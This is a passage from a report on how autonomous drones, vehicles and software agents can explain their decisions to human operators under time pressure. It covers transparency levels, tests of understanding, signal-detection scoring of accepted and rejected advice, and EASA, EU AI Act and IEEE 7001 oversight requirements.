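# Explaining an autonomous system's decisions to its operator in real time

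## The operator, the time available and the kinds of explanation

Autonomous drones, vehicles, ships and software agents carry out tasks without step-by-step commands, but most still have an operator, a person responsible for approving, supervising or overriding the system while it runs. The operator may have only seconds to judge what the system is doing. Researchers in real-time explanation study what the operator needs to know in that time. They use "explanation" to mean information about why the system acts, advises or predicts as it does.

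In one example, a search drone's camera software detects mist, and the drone drops lower and slows down so that the camera can still pick out a person on the ground. A box on the operator's screen shows the new behaviour, the changes in speed and altitude, and the cause. The operator can acknowledge, suspend or reconfigure the change while other drones move about on the same map. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, designed this display for a system called DroneResponse and tested it with recordings of simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long. The drone does not wait for a response, so if the software is wrong about the mist, or the lower path runs towards a power line, the operator has to notice soon enough to stop it.

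### Roles and time budgets

The time budget is the number of seconds between when information reaches the operator and the last moment a response still helps. It depends a good deal on what happens if the operator does nothing.

When a system needs the operator's consent to act, the operator is responding to a proposal. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the human in this position a gate, and they include routine sign-offs if the decision cannot take effect without them. The system sets no deadline, but circumstances usually do. For example, a target may move away, a battery may drain, or a software flaw may stay open to attackers. The operator can therefore take longer to read an explanation, but each second of delay does some harm, possibly to someone else.

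When the system goes ahead unless someone stops it, the operator is supervising. Baum and Laux call this human a switch. They point out that a widely used scale of automation levels presents the change from gate to switch as just another small step. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves; at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". The change is large for anyone designing an explanation, because an operator who is still reading when the time runs out at level 6 has let the action through, whereas at level 5 it would have waited for approval.

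Veto windows differ widely. A drone that has slowed for mist can speed up again, so a late correction still helps. A pilot of a large drone on a collision course has less time. Detect-and-avoid displays for such aircraft typically raise a caution about a minute before the predicted loss of safe separation, which leaves time to call air traffic control, and a warning at about half a minute or less, when the pilot has to manoeuvre at once. Sometimes there is no window. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which is too fast for anyone to correct, although a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The US National Academies describe a similar case in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that the Navy planned to install on its Triton drone. Closing speeds and communication delays force the aircraft to manoeuvre by itself, and the operator has to learn of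 the manoeuvre as soon as possible afterwards. An explanation at that point is too late to improve the manoeuvre, but it can help with the next decision, such as how to bring the aircraft back to its route.

The remaining role is taking over control when the system can no longer do the job. In one DroneResponse mission, a drone's automatic return failed, its status changed to "Needs Human Control", and a picture of a handheld controller blinked beside it. Of seven people with drone experience who watched, six noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. In an automated car, the corresponding signal is a takeover request. Taking over requires more time than a yes-or-no decision because the operator must find out where the vehicle is, what has failed and what lies ahead, and then steer. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, also warns in its design standard for automation that less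 active involvement may weaken users' understanding and lengthen their responses in an emergency. An operator can therefore probably do less in ten seconds after a long quiet period than in the middle of a busy one.

One person can hold several of these roles within an hour. In the design described in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025), a drone delays any action that its software flags as uncertain, costly or ethically complex, and refers it to the operator. The drones take all other actions without waiting, but the operator can inspect their reasons and intervene at any time. Roles also change over the years. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and defend software, describes a shift from approving each action, to monitoring a stream of actions, to reading a summary afterwards. It argues that when a system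 patches a security flaw in seconds, an approval step becomes a bottleneck and people will remove it. This is a forecast about incentives, and the paper doesn't count the organisations that have removed the step. But it does suggest that an explanation written for an operator who approves each action may end up being used by one who monitors actions and can intervene, with far less time to read it.

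### What the explanation is about

There are several kinds of explanation, and the mist drone shows two of them. Its software first predicts that there is mist, where "prediction" has the machine-learning sense of a judgement that could be wrong. It then makes the drone fly lower and slower. The display explains this action by giving its purpose, which is to keep the ground visible. Explaining the prediction requires evidence, so Agrawal and Cleland-Huang placed the relevant video frames inside the explanation box, where operators could check the claim without searching the screen. Other predictions concern the future, such as whether the battery will last, and a video frame cannot confirm those.

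An action can follow from its stated reason even when that reason is based on a wrong prediction. In one test mission, the software mistook an object on the ground for a person, and the drone began to track it. "Tracking because a person was detected" was an accurate account of the action, but the prediction was wrong. An operator who checked only whether the action followed from the stated reason would have missed the error.

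Explaining one decision as it happens is different from teaching how the system works in general. Bhaskara's (2017) review for the Australian defence department's research group, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, summarises a model by Lyons that covers both. In this model, the operator should know the robot's current task, goals and progress, as well as why its makers built it, how it analyses data and how it senses its surroundings. Lyons's example is a robot that finds emergency zones by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can tell what to doubt if someone tampers with the ground sensors.

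Operators can learn how a system generally behaves during training, when they are not under time pressure. This gives them a mental model, a working picture of the system's behavior, so messages during a mission can be short. "Mist: flying lower" is enough for someone who already knows that the drone gives up speed for image quality. A newcomer reading the same message would learn that something had changed but would have to guess why. What an operator can take in during a mission therefore depends partly on earlier training, and tests on untrained volunteers may understate how well terse displays work for professionals.

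### Situation awareness and workload

Nearly all the experiments use two ideas from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. One is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1995 as a state of knowledge about a changing environment. It has three levels, each building on the one before. At level 1 a person perceives the relevant elements, as when a fighter pilot sees three enemy aircraft, their positions and their speed. At level 2 the person comprehends what the elements mean together, such as that aircraft so close to one another in that place have a particular objective. At level 3 the person projects what will happen next, such as how likely an attack is.

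Critics have called the concept of situation awareness circular, because an investigator infers from a bad response that awareness was lost and then explains the bad response by that loss. Experimenters can avoid this by questioning people about the scene separately from measuring how well they act. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang did so by freezing the video after a drone had explained itself and asking viewers what was going on. Such measures have their own problems, which this report discusses with the tests of understanding.

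The answers show why it is useful to distinguish the levels. When the drone tracked the wrong object, 87.5% of the untrained viewers knew what it was doing, but most did not realize that it was acting on a mistake. On questions about the state of the mission, including whether the drone had acted properly, they were right only 23% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% in the mission where the drone had correctly detected mist.

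The other idea is mental workload, which van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* as the allocation of limited internal resources to external demands. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that people fill in about a task they have just done. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the task felt), performance, effort and frustration. A shorter "raw" version omits the step in which people weight the scales by importance. The scores measure how hard the work felt, which need not match how much of the situation a person took in.

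Van de Merwe and colleagues observe that added information could arguably either raise or lower an operator's workload. More material on a screen means more to process, but an operator who can see directly what the system is doing no longer has to work it out from its behaviour. Which effect is larger may depend as much on the layout of the display as on the amount of information it shows.

### The three levels of transparency

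Van de Merwe and colleagues distinguish two meanings of transparency. In teleoperation, a transparent system lets the operator work as if handling the distant object directly. In work on autonomous systems, a transparent system lets the operator see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The second meaning applies here, and it is broader than explanation because only the "why" counts as explanation. For example, a map that shows a drone's position and planned path makes the drone more transparent without explaining its decisions.

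Most experiments on the subject that name a framework use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* defines transparency as an interface's ability to support the operator's comprehension of an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Bhaskara at one point defines it as the operator's awareness of those things. An experimenter using the first definition can add transparency to an interface and find that people understand less, a result the second definition makes impossible.

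The model sorts information into levels that echo Endsley's. Written out for the mist drone, with invented wording and figures, they might look like this:

| Level | Content | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | "Drone 2: searching for missing person. Descending to 15 m and slowing to 3 m/s." |
| 2 | Reasons and constraints | "Mist detected. Camera cannot pick out a person from the planned height of 30 m." |
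| 3 | Expected outcome and its uncertainty | "Search will finish about 6 minutes late, with enough battery to return. Uncertain whether the mist will thicken." |

Chen and colleagues say that their levels, unlike Endsley's, need not build on one another. They suggest that when time is short, an operator may be able to decide from the proposed action and the projected outcome alone, which means levels 1 and 3 without the reasons. They report no test of this. Leaving out the reasons would be risky for the mist drone, because an operator who reads only that the drone is descending and will finish late has no cue to check the video for mist, and so no easy way to discover that the detection was false. It looks safer where the operator can recognize a bad plan from its projected outcome, for example when a route would end with an empty battery.

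Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to make people trust a system more, since somebody who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They want operators to accept good advice and turn down bad advice (a correct rejection). Accepting bad advice is overreliance. They also expect added information to increase workload, though a display can offset some of the increase by calculating things the operator would otherwise work out mentally, such as the chance of success.

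Experimenters have assigned different information to the levels. Bhaskara compared five studies and found that all of them began with a basic plan or status and then added the system's reasoning, but the higher levels differed. Studies by Selkowitz, Stowers and their colleagues next added predicted outcomes, then uncertainty in a fourth level. Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty directly after the reasoning, with notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Wright and colleagues, whose participants guided a convoy, began with "Change to convoy path recommended", then added that there was dense fog in the area, and at the top level added only how old the report was. The report's age is not a projection, and it seems to have left participants with an ambiguity to resolve. If "high transparency" helped in one study and hurt in another, the two studies may therefore have tested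 different kinds of information. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review that raised the same concern about experiments based on SAT.

### The cost of reading

An explanation can help an operator catch an error, but reading it takes time and attention that the operator needs in order to act. The messages in the table total 48 words. At a comfortable reading pace of about four words a second, all three levels take about 12 seconds to read, and level 1 alone takes about 4. The operator also needs time to check the claim against the video, decide and press the button. The reading time matters little if the operator has a minute, but it takes up most of a 15-second window. If a second drone reports during that window, the operator has to choose which message to leave unread. One of the experienced viewers told Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, "I only had time to read the event details for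 the purple drone."

In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, when two drones changed behaviour at once, 64% of the untrained viewers who saw brief labels beside the drones understood both events, compared with 48% of those who saw detailed explanation boxes. Median workload scores were almost the same, 86.0 with the labels and 84.5 with the boxes, so the workload questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in understanding. The evidence is thin because only 78 people took part, an average of about 16 for each of the five videos, and all of them watched recordings they could not influence. The study also cannot establish its conclusion that explanations made viewers more inclined to accept a drone's mistakes, because no group watched a video without explanations.

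They tried to limit the detail by showing the full box only when the software's confidence in its own decision was low. This sensibly directs the operator's attention to the uncertain decisions. But in one of their videos the software reported mist with high confidence where there was none, so the rule kept the box, with its video frames, off the screen.

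## How understandability is judged: tests and official criteria

A display can pass one test of understanding and fail another, even with the same person watching the same event. Suppose an operator reads the message "Mist: flying lower" in the mission where the software reported mist that was not there. She can say why the drone is descending and predict that it will climb again once the software stops detecting mist. She takes in the message in two seconds and later rates it as clear, but she also lets the drone act on a mistake. Researchers have used each of these results to judge whether people understand an explanation.

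| Test | What counts as understanding | Use under a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the task and asking questions | Correct answers about the scene, the system's reasons or what comes next | In simulators only, and the freeze stops the clock |
| Predicting the system's next action | A forecast that matches what the system does | Better in training, because answering takes up the operator's time |
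| Comprehension time | A correct answer, together with the seconds it took | Yes, if the tester compares it with the time budget |
| Accepting or rejecting advice | Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice | Yes, because the operator's decision is the measurement |
| Rating one's own satisfaction | The person's opinion of the explanation | Only afterwards |

### Asking about the situation

The best-known way of freezing a task is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The experimenter stops a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens, asks questions and checks the answers against the simulator's record. For the mist drone, the experimenter might ask how high it is flying, why it slowed down and whether its battery will last the search, which would cover Endsley's three levels. Sanneman, Tucker and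 Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, point out that researchers have validated SAGAT and linked situation awareness to performance and error rates. Most tests designed specifically for explanations lack that support.

Because a freeze stops the clock, a participant can spend a minute on a question about an event that allowed ten seconds for a response. An experimenter can partly correct for this by freezing the task when that time runs out, so that the answers reflect what the participant had taken in by the deadline. But if a freeze follows every message, participants will learn to study each message for the questions, which a working operator has no reason to do.

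A blank screen also makes the questions a test of memory. An operator who never memorises altitudes, because the display always shows them, would do badly on a question about altitude but might still fly the mission well. The Situation Present Assessment Method avoids this by leaving the screens on and asking questions while the task continues. The experimenter times the answers, assuming that a person who already knows will answer faster than one who has to look. The method works under time pressure, but it gives a busy operator one more thing to do.

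The choice of questions can matter as much as the method. Most of Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's untrained viewers knew that the drone was tracking something but missed that it was tracking the wrong object. A researcher who had asked only what the drone was doing would have reported that people understood it well. Asking whether the detection was correct is more informative, but it also prompts participants to check later detections, so it is best asked last.

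Researchers can also ask people what the system will do next. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this forward simulation. They describe a harder version, in which people say what would have to change for the system to decide differently. Both suit training, where an instructor wants to know whether a newcomer has a working mental model. (Sanneman and colleagues scored people's grasp of an agent's goals in a related way, by having them rank features and pick out the best demonstration.)

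Prediction scores are easy to inflate. If a drone stays on its route in 95 of 100 cases, someone who always answers "it will stay on its route" scores 95% without reading any explanations. The test therefore needs plenty of cases in which the system does something unusual. Even then, a good score shows only that a person can follow the system's reasoning, including reasoning that starts from a false detection. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) compared participants who predicted an AI's decisions about the fat content of meals with participants who made those decisions themselves with the AI's help. Results on the prediction task did not predict results on the decision task. The study did not involve controlling a vehicle, but it gives a reason not to treat prediction tests as a substitute for watching people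 make decisions.

### Comprehension time

Doshi-Velez and Kim count the time a user has available as part of what defines the task. People making decisions at a hospital bedside or in a running plant need an explanation they can grasp quickly, whereas a scientist may be willing to spend hours on a model. An explanation that an analyst understands when reviewing yesterday's flights could therefore be useless to the operator who had to decide during one of them. A study with no limit on reading time tests only whether people in the analyst's position can understand the explanation.

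Lage and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how different kinds of complexity affect reading. Their explanations were sets of if-then rules that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants recruited online worked out what the system would recommend, checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules, or judged whether it would still be correct if one of the inputs changed. The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts in them and how often terms recurred, and recorded response time, accuracy and how difficult people found the task.

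More complex explanations generally took longer, and new concepts slowed people more than repeated terms did. This held across the tasks and in both the food and the medicine settings. A new concept is a label that stands for a combination of conditions. In a drone display, for example, "low-visibility profile active" could stand for "mist or smoke detected, and planned height above 20 metres". The label saves seven or eight words, but a reader who doesn't know it has to find the definition, hold it in mind and apply it. Comprehension can therefore take much longer than a word count suggests. Operators who learned the label in training might not be slowed in this way, but Lage and colleagues tested people who were meeting the concepts for the first time.

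Their participants also had nothing else to do. An operator has to notice the message, interrupt another task and then return to it, so times from an experiment with no other tasks are probably closer to a minimum than to the times on a mission.

A useful measure of comprehension time is how long people take to answer a question about the explanation correctly, because someone who ignores the explanation can respond quickly without understanding it. When there is a deadline, the share of people who finish in time is more useful than the typical time. Suppose an operator has 15 seconds and needs 5 of them to check the video and press a button, which leaves 10 for the explanation. Even with a median comprehension time of 8 seconds, if one reading in five takes longer than 10 seconds, the operator won't have time to both read and check one message in five.

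### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

When the operator's job is to approve or refuse proposals, researchers can measure the decision itself. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), for example, 131 undergraduates chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A software aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Participants had at most 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle. Researchers can score such decisions by the hit rate, which is the share of good advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of bad advice that they turn down.

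Researchers need both rates because overall accuracy can conceal a great deal. Take an invented case in which the system's advice is right on 80 of 100 missions:

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Correct decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80% | 1.03 |
| Operator B | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 80% | 0.68 |
| Accepting everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80% | No discrimination |

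Both operators are correct on 80 missions. So is someone who presses "accept" every time without looking at the screen. The last column, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures sensitivity, meaning how well a person tells good advice from bad. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is the share of bad advice that the person accepts, or 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal bell curve. It gives the point, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(90%) is about 1.28.

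The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each proposal leaves the operator with an impression of how good it is. Impressions of good proposals form one bell curve and impressions of bad proposals form another, of equal width and centred lower down. The operator accepts everything that seems better than some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′, so a larger value means that good and bad proposals look more different to that person. Operator A accepts 90% of the good proposals and 60% of the bad ones, which gives 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Operator B accepts 97.5% and 90%, which gives 1.96 − 1.28 = 0.68. Someone who accepts good and bad proposals at the same rate, whatever that rate is, scores 0. (The formula has no value for accepting everything, because z(100%) is infinite.)

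Operator B also has a lower threshold and accepts almost anything. This tendency is called bias, and a display can change it without helping anyone tell good advice from bad. In the experiment with uncrewed vehicles, some participants saw whether the aid's confidence in each recommendation was rated "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the rating was lower, they rejected more of the bad advice but also accepted less of the good advice. Overall, they did no better than participants who had no confidence information. Reporting only the correct rejections on the low-confidence missions would have made the feature look successful.

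The measure d′ does not reflect how much harm each type of error does. Operators A and B each make 20 errors, but A wrongly accepts 12 bad proposals and B wrongly accepts 18. A is therefore the better operator whenever accepting a bad proposal does more harm than rejecting a good one.

These scores also depend on a small number of bad proposals. If A had rejected one fewer and B one more, B would lead by 0.92 to 0.90, so 100 missions are too few to show which is better. With a working system that is wrong once in 100 decisions, an operator would need about 2,000 decisions to meet 20 errors, so experimenters make the advice wrong more often. The 2024 experiment used 75% reliability partly to obtain enough data. But people check unreliable systems more. In an earlier experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2023), described in the same paper, people rejected less of the bad advice when the automation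 was more reliable. The correct rejection rate measured with a system that errs a quarter of the time may therefore be higher than operators would achieve with one that seldom errs.

For deadlines, this is still the most direct test in the table. It requires no extra question, and the time limit applies to the decision itself. It works less well for an operator who watches and can veto, since her silence may mean she judged the action correct or was still reading when time ran out. An experimenter can separate these cases by recording what she looked at or by asking her afterwards. In real operations, someone must also establish later which of the system's decisions were wrong, and a refused plan leaves no outcome to check.

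### Ratings of one's own understanding

The easiest method is to ask people what they thought of the explanation. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) presents a widely used satisfaction scale, on which users rate how far they agree with statements such as that an explanation is sufficiently detailed or helps them understand how the system works. These ratings help identify messages that people dislike or cannot read. Like NASA-TLX workload ratings, however, they record only how something felt.

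A short, fluent message is easy to follow, and people may mistake that ease for understanding the situation. The operator who read "Mist: flying lower" had no difficulty with it, partly because the message left out the video that would have raised a doubt. No one told her at the time that the detection was false, so she had no reason to think less of the message. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found similar overconfidence about everyday objects. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it.

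Buçinca and colleagues found that ratings did not predict performance, even when the same people had just made real decisions with the AI's help. But the two sometimes agree, as in the 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles, which measured both. There, the more transparent display improved people's decisions and raised their ratings of trust and usability.

### EASA's criteria for aviation

Official criteria could settle which of these tests a manufacturer has to pass, and how well. The most detailed guidance comes from aviation. In March 2024, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2024) published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on artificial intelligence, intended for companies that will seek approval of machine-learning systems. The paper describes the agency's early expectations, and EASA says it is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

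The document separates explanations for engineers and investigators from "operational explainability", which is for pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff while they work. How much operational explainability a system needs depends on its authority. A display that only helps a crew see other traffic needs nothing beyond existing design rules. An assistant that recommends where to divert needs to explain its recommendation, because a person has to judge it. When one person on the ground oversees a system across several aircraft, the agency expects that person to need enough explanation to override it.

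EASA says that explainability must be broken down into attributes before it can be measured, and it proposes understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It calls an explanation relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether the decision or action was appropriate. A message that explains the system's reasoning clearly may still not be relevant, because it may give the operator no way to judge the result. EASA says an explanation could include the goal of the action, the assumptions behind the system's training, the system's usual way of reasoning, the features of the situation it considered, any trade-off it made between safety and cost, and the source of its data. For the last of these, EASA gives the example of two pilots who need to know that they are using the same weather source.

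Showing all of that would take too long in an emergency. The agency addresses this in its objective on level of abstraction, meaning the amount of detail. The applicant has to set the detail according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. When time is critical, the explanation needs to be concise, since a long one loses its value if the user can't absorb it. When workload is low, the system can give more detail. Users may also adjust the detail in advance, or the system may adapt it to the context within limits the designer has fixed.

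The advice on trust is more doubtful. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation, while those with low trust may ask for more detail. This plausibly describes what people want, but a trusting user is also the most likely to accept bad advice, and a shorter explanation gives that user fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. A designer who followed users' preferences could remove evidence from the people who most need it.

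EASA distinguishes what people learn before an operation from what they receive during it. Training gives them "latent explainability", knowledge they can later use to work out why the system did something. During the operation, the system should inform the crew before it takes an action that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft performs. Advance notice also avoids startling people. Explanations of short-term, tactical actions should generally come before the action, and users should be able to request more detail. In a time-critical situation, however, EASA says there will be "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation, and the system can give it afterwards.

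EASA's objective on detail calls for concise explanations when time is critical, but its guidance on timing allows for no explanation. Both could be right, depending on how much time the pilot has. A short reason might be useful to a pilot with 30 seconds to act, but probably not to one with 3. EASA doesn't tell designers how many seconds should separate the two cases.

This part of the guidance also sets no pass mark for comprehension, reading time or the rejection of bad advice. The objective on validity, which is close to what researchers call faithfulness, requires the applicant to ensure that explanations are valid but does not suggest how to show this. A manufacturer could fairly easily turn the definition of relevance into a test. It could show trained pilots a mixture of good and bad proposals, give them the time they would have in flight, and compare how well they tell the two apart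 with and without the explanation. EASA would still have to decide how large an improvement is enough and how many bad proposals the test must contain.

The agency has since moved towards binding rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, which EASA describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. That second proposal is not in the list of recent work in EASA (2026), a paper the agency prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. The agency says there that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context", and it suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions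 as well as normal ones. Those are sensible questions, but two regulators could answer them differently about the same display.

On 3 June 2026 EASA also released a draft Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote from the operation or absent from it (EASA, 2026). Time budgets matter most when the human is remote, because one person may be responsible for several aircraft and have no view from a cockpit.

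### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many industries, contains a more general duty. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. In the consolidated text of July 2026, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can

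- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

All of this applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The tests described above could be adapted to each item. For example, freeze questions could cover anomalies, and the correct rejection rate would show overreliance. However, the article specifies no test and doesn't say how quickly an overseer must be able to do any of these things. Its most measurable requirement is that at least two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

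*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways auditors might check compliance. One is a checklist covering points such as whether the overseer has received adequate training and whether there is a stop button. The other is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set period and auditors count how many faulty outputs they detect and correctly override. Checklists are cheap, but a company could tick every item even if its operators missed most errors. Experiments measure what the law is meant to achieve, but they need specialists, may need repeating after each software update or change of staff, and may produce results that don't carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues favour some combination, perhaps using an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. They warn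 that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

The AI Act's requirement about awareness of automation bias shows the difficulty. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the problems of enforcing it and argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. An operator can know that people rely too much on machines and still accept a bad proposal with four seconds left. A signed training record would prove that she knew, but finding out whether the knowledge had any effect would require examining her decisions.

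Article 14 does not bind anyone yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review (2026) reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in law enforcement and critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for high-risk AI embedded in products is 2 August 2028, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing trade association Leaseurope.

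Article 14 applies only indirectly to many of the machines in this field. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. In civil aviation, the existing authorities keep control. Under the amended law, as quoted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" in new aviation rules on AI safety components. So what Article 14 means in practice for a civil drone will depend largely on the specifications EASA is now drafting.

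### IEEE 7001

The engineering association IEEE wrote its 2021 standard 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, to make transparency measurable. The draft, which Winfield and colleagues (2021) describe in *IEEE P7001*, defines separate scales for different groups, including users, bystanders, safety certifiers and accident investigators. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. These grades are unrelated to the three levels of transparency that most experiments use.

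For users, grade 1 requires documentation of how the system works and what it will do in various circumstances, and grade 2 adds interactive training material. Grade 3 lets the user ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done, and grade 4 lets the user ask what it would do in a given situation. Grade 5 requires a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and circumstances.

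Assessors can check these requirements in a way they can't check "as appropriate and proportionate", because two of them should agree on whether a drone has a function that answers "why did you do that?" However, they would be measuring the equipment. The grades don't require that a user understand the answer, or understand it within a given time. They also rank continuous explanation above explanation on request, although an operator with several drones and a few seconds may do better with less text on the screen. A drone could reach grade 3 with an explanation that takes ten seconds to read, even if its operator never has more than six.

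## Theories of how much to explain, and when

A six-second explanation can help only if people can take it in within six seconds. Psychologists have studied the limits of attention and how experts decide under pressure, and engineers have built some of their findings into formulas for choosing how much to explain and when. Few of these theories come from experiments in which someone had to judge a machine's advice before a deadline, so they are more useful for suggesting designs than for showing which design works.

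### Attention and channels

The psychologist Nelson Cowan (2001) estimated that people can keep only about four separate things in mind at once. The level 1, 2 and 3 messages for the mist drone contain at least eight: the task, the new height, the new speed, the mist, the planned height, the delay, the battery's state and the uncertainty about the weather. An operator who reads all of them and then turns to the video will probably have forgotten some by the time she decides. The numbers should therefore stay on the screen, where she can look them up.

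Sanneman and colleagues point out that a person who receives too much information may process only part of it, or none. An operator can stop reading at any point, so the message should open with whatever is most likely to change her decision. The mist drone's message should open with the detection of mist, because the detection could be false. If it opens with the drone's descent, she spends the first seconds reading what the map already shows.

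Capacity also depends on the channel. The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed the multiple resource model, which divides mental capacity into partly separate pools. Seeing and hearing draw on different pools, as do words and spatial layouts, and speaking and moving one's hands. Two tasks interfere less when they use different pools. An operator who is searching a video for a missing person can therefore hear the explanation "Mist, flying lower" without looking away.

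Speech has drawbacks too. The full 48-word message would take 19 seconds to hear at about two and a half words a second, compared with 12 seconds to read, and a listener can't skim. A spoken message can also overlap with a radio call. Reading and listening both involve processing language, so an operator reading one drone's report may miss a spoken message from another. Under the model, speech suits a few urgent words, text suits details, and a mark on the map suits anything about location.

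### Recognising a situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders about hard decisions they had made. Most said they had recognised the situation as a familiar type, thought of an action that usually suited it, and imagined carrying it out. They said they had then gone ahead unless they foresaw a problem, without comparing options. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

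Experts who recognize a situation also expect certain things to happen next, and they notice a mistake when those things don't happen. In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led his crew into a house with what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. He did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards.

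If operators decide this way, a list of scored options suits them badly because it makes them compare options, which they would not otherwise do. A better message would name the type of situation, show the cue that led the software to it, and state what the operator should see if the software is right. For the mist drone, this might be a video frame with the words "Mist: ground should clear below 20 m". If the drone reaches 15 metres and the picture looks the same, its operator has reason to doubt the detection, much as the lieutenant doubted his kitchen fire.

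The evidence comes mainly from people's memories of their own decisions, which they tend to remember as tidier than they were. Recognition also works only for people who have learned the right patterns. Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that people develop reliable intuition when their surroundings behave regularly and they soon find out whether they were right. An experienced search pilot may have reliable intuition about mist, but she is much less likely to have it about the mistakes image-recognition software makes, especially after an update.

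### Contrastive explanations

A complete answer to "why did the drone descend?" could go on for pages, covering the search plan, the camera, the weather and the law. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Tim Miller (2019) reviewed research from philosophy and the social sciences on how people decide what to include. He argued that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative, which he called the foil. A good answer gives the difference between the two cases and leaves out what they have in common.

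This helps when time is short, because an explanation that draws a contrast can be short and still specific. An operator who wonders why the drone descended instead of staying at 30 metres needs only to be told "Camera can't see the ground through mist from 30 m". She doesn't need to hear about the missing person or the route, which would be the same at either height.

However, the software has to guess which foil she has in mind. If she was wondering why the drone descended instead of flying home, she needs to know about the battery and how thick the mist is near the ground. If the software guesses wrong, even a good explanation wastes several seconds. Under a deadline, the safest guess is probably the plan she last saw or approved, since she will have noticed a departure from it.

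A contrast between two actions also assumes that the system is right about the mist. A contrast between two predictions would be easier to check. For example, "Mist, not a dirty lens: far trees blurred, near trees sharp" gives the operator something to look for in the video. Miller's argument draws on how people explain things to one another, so it supports this kind of wording but doesn't show how much of it an operator can use in ten seconds.

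### How much detail, and at what stage

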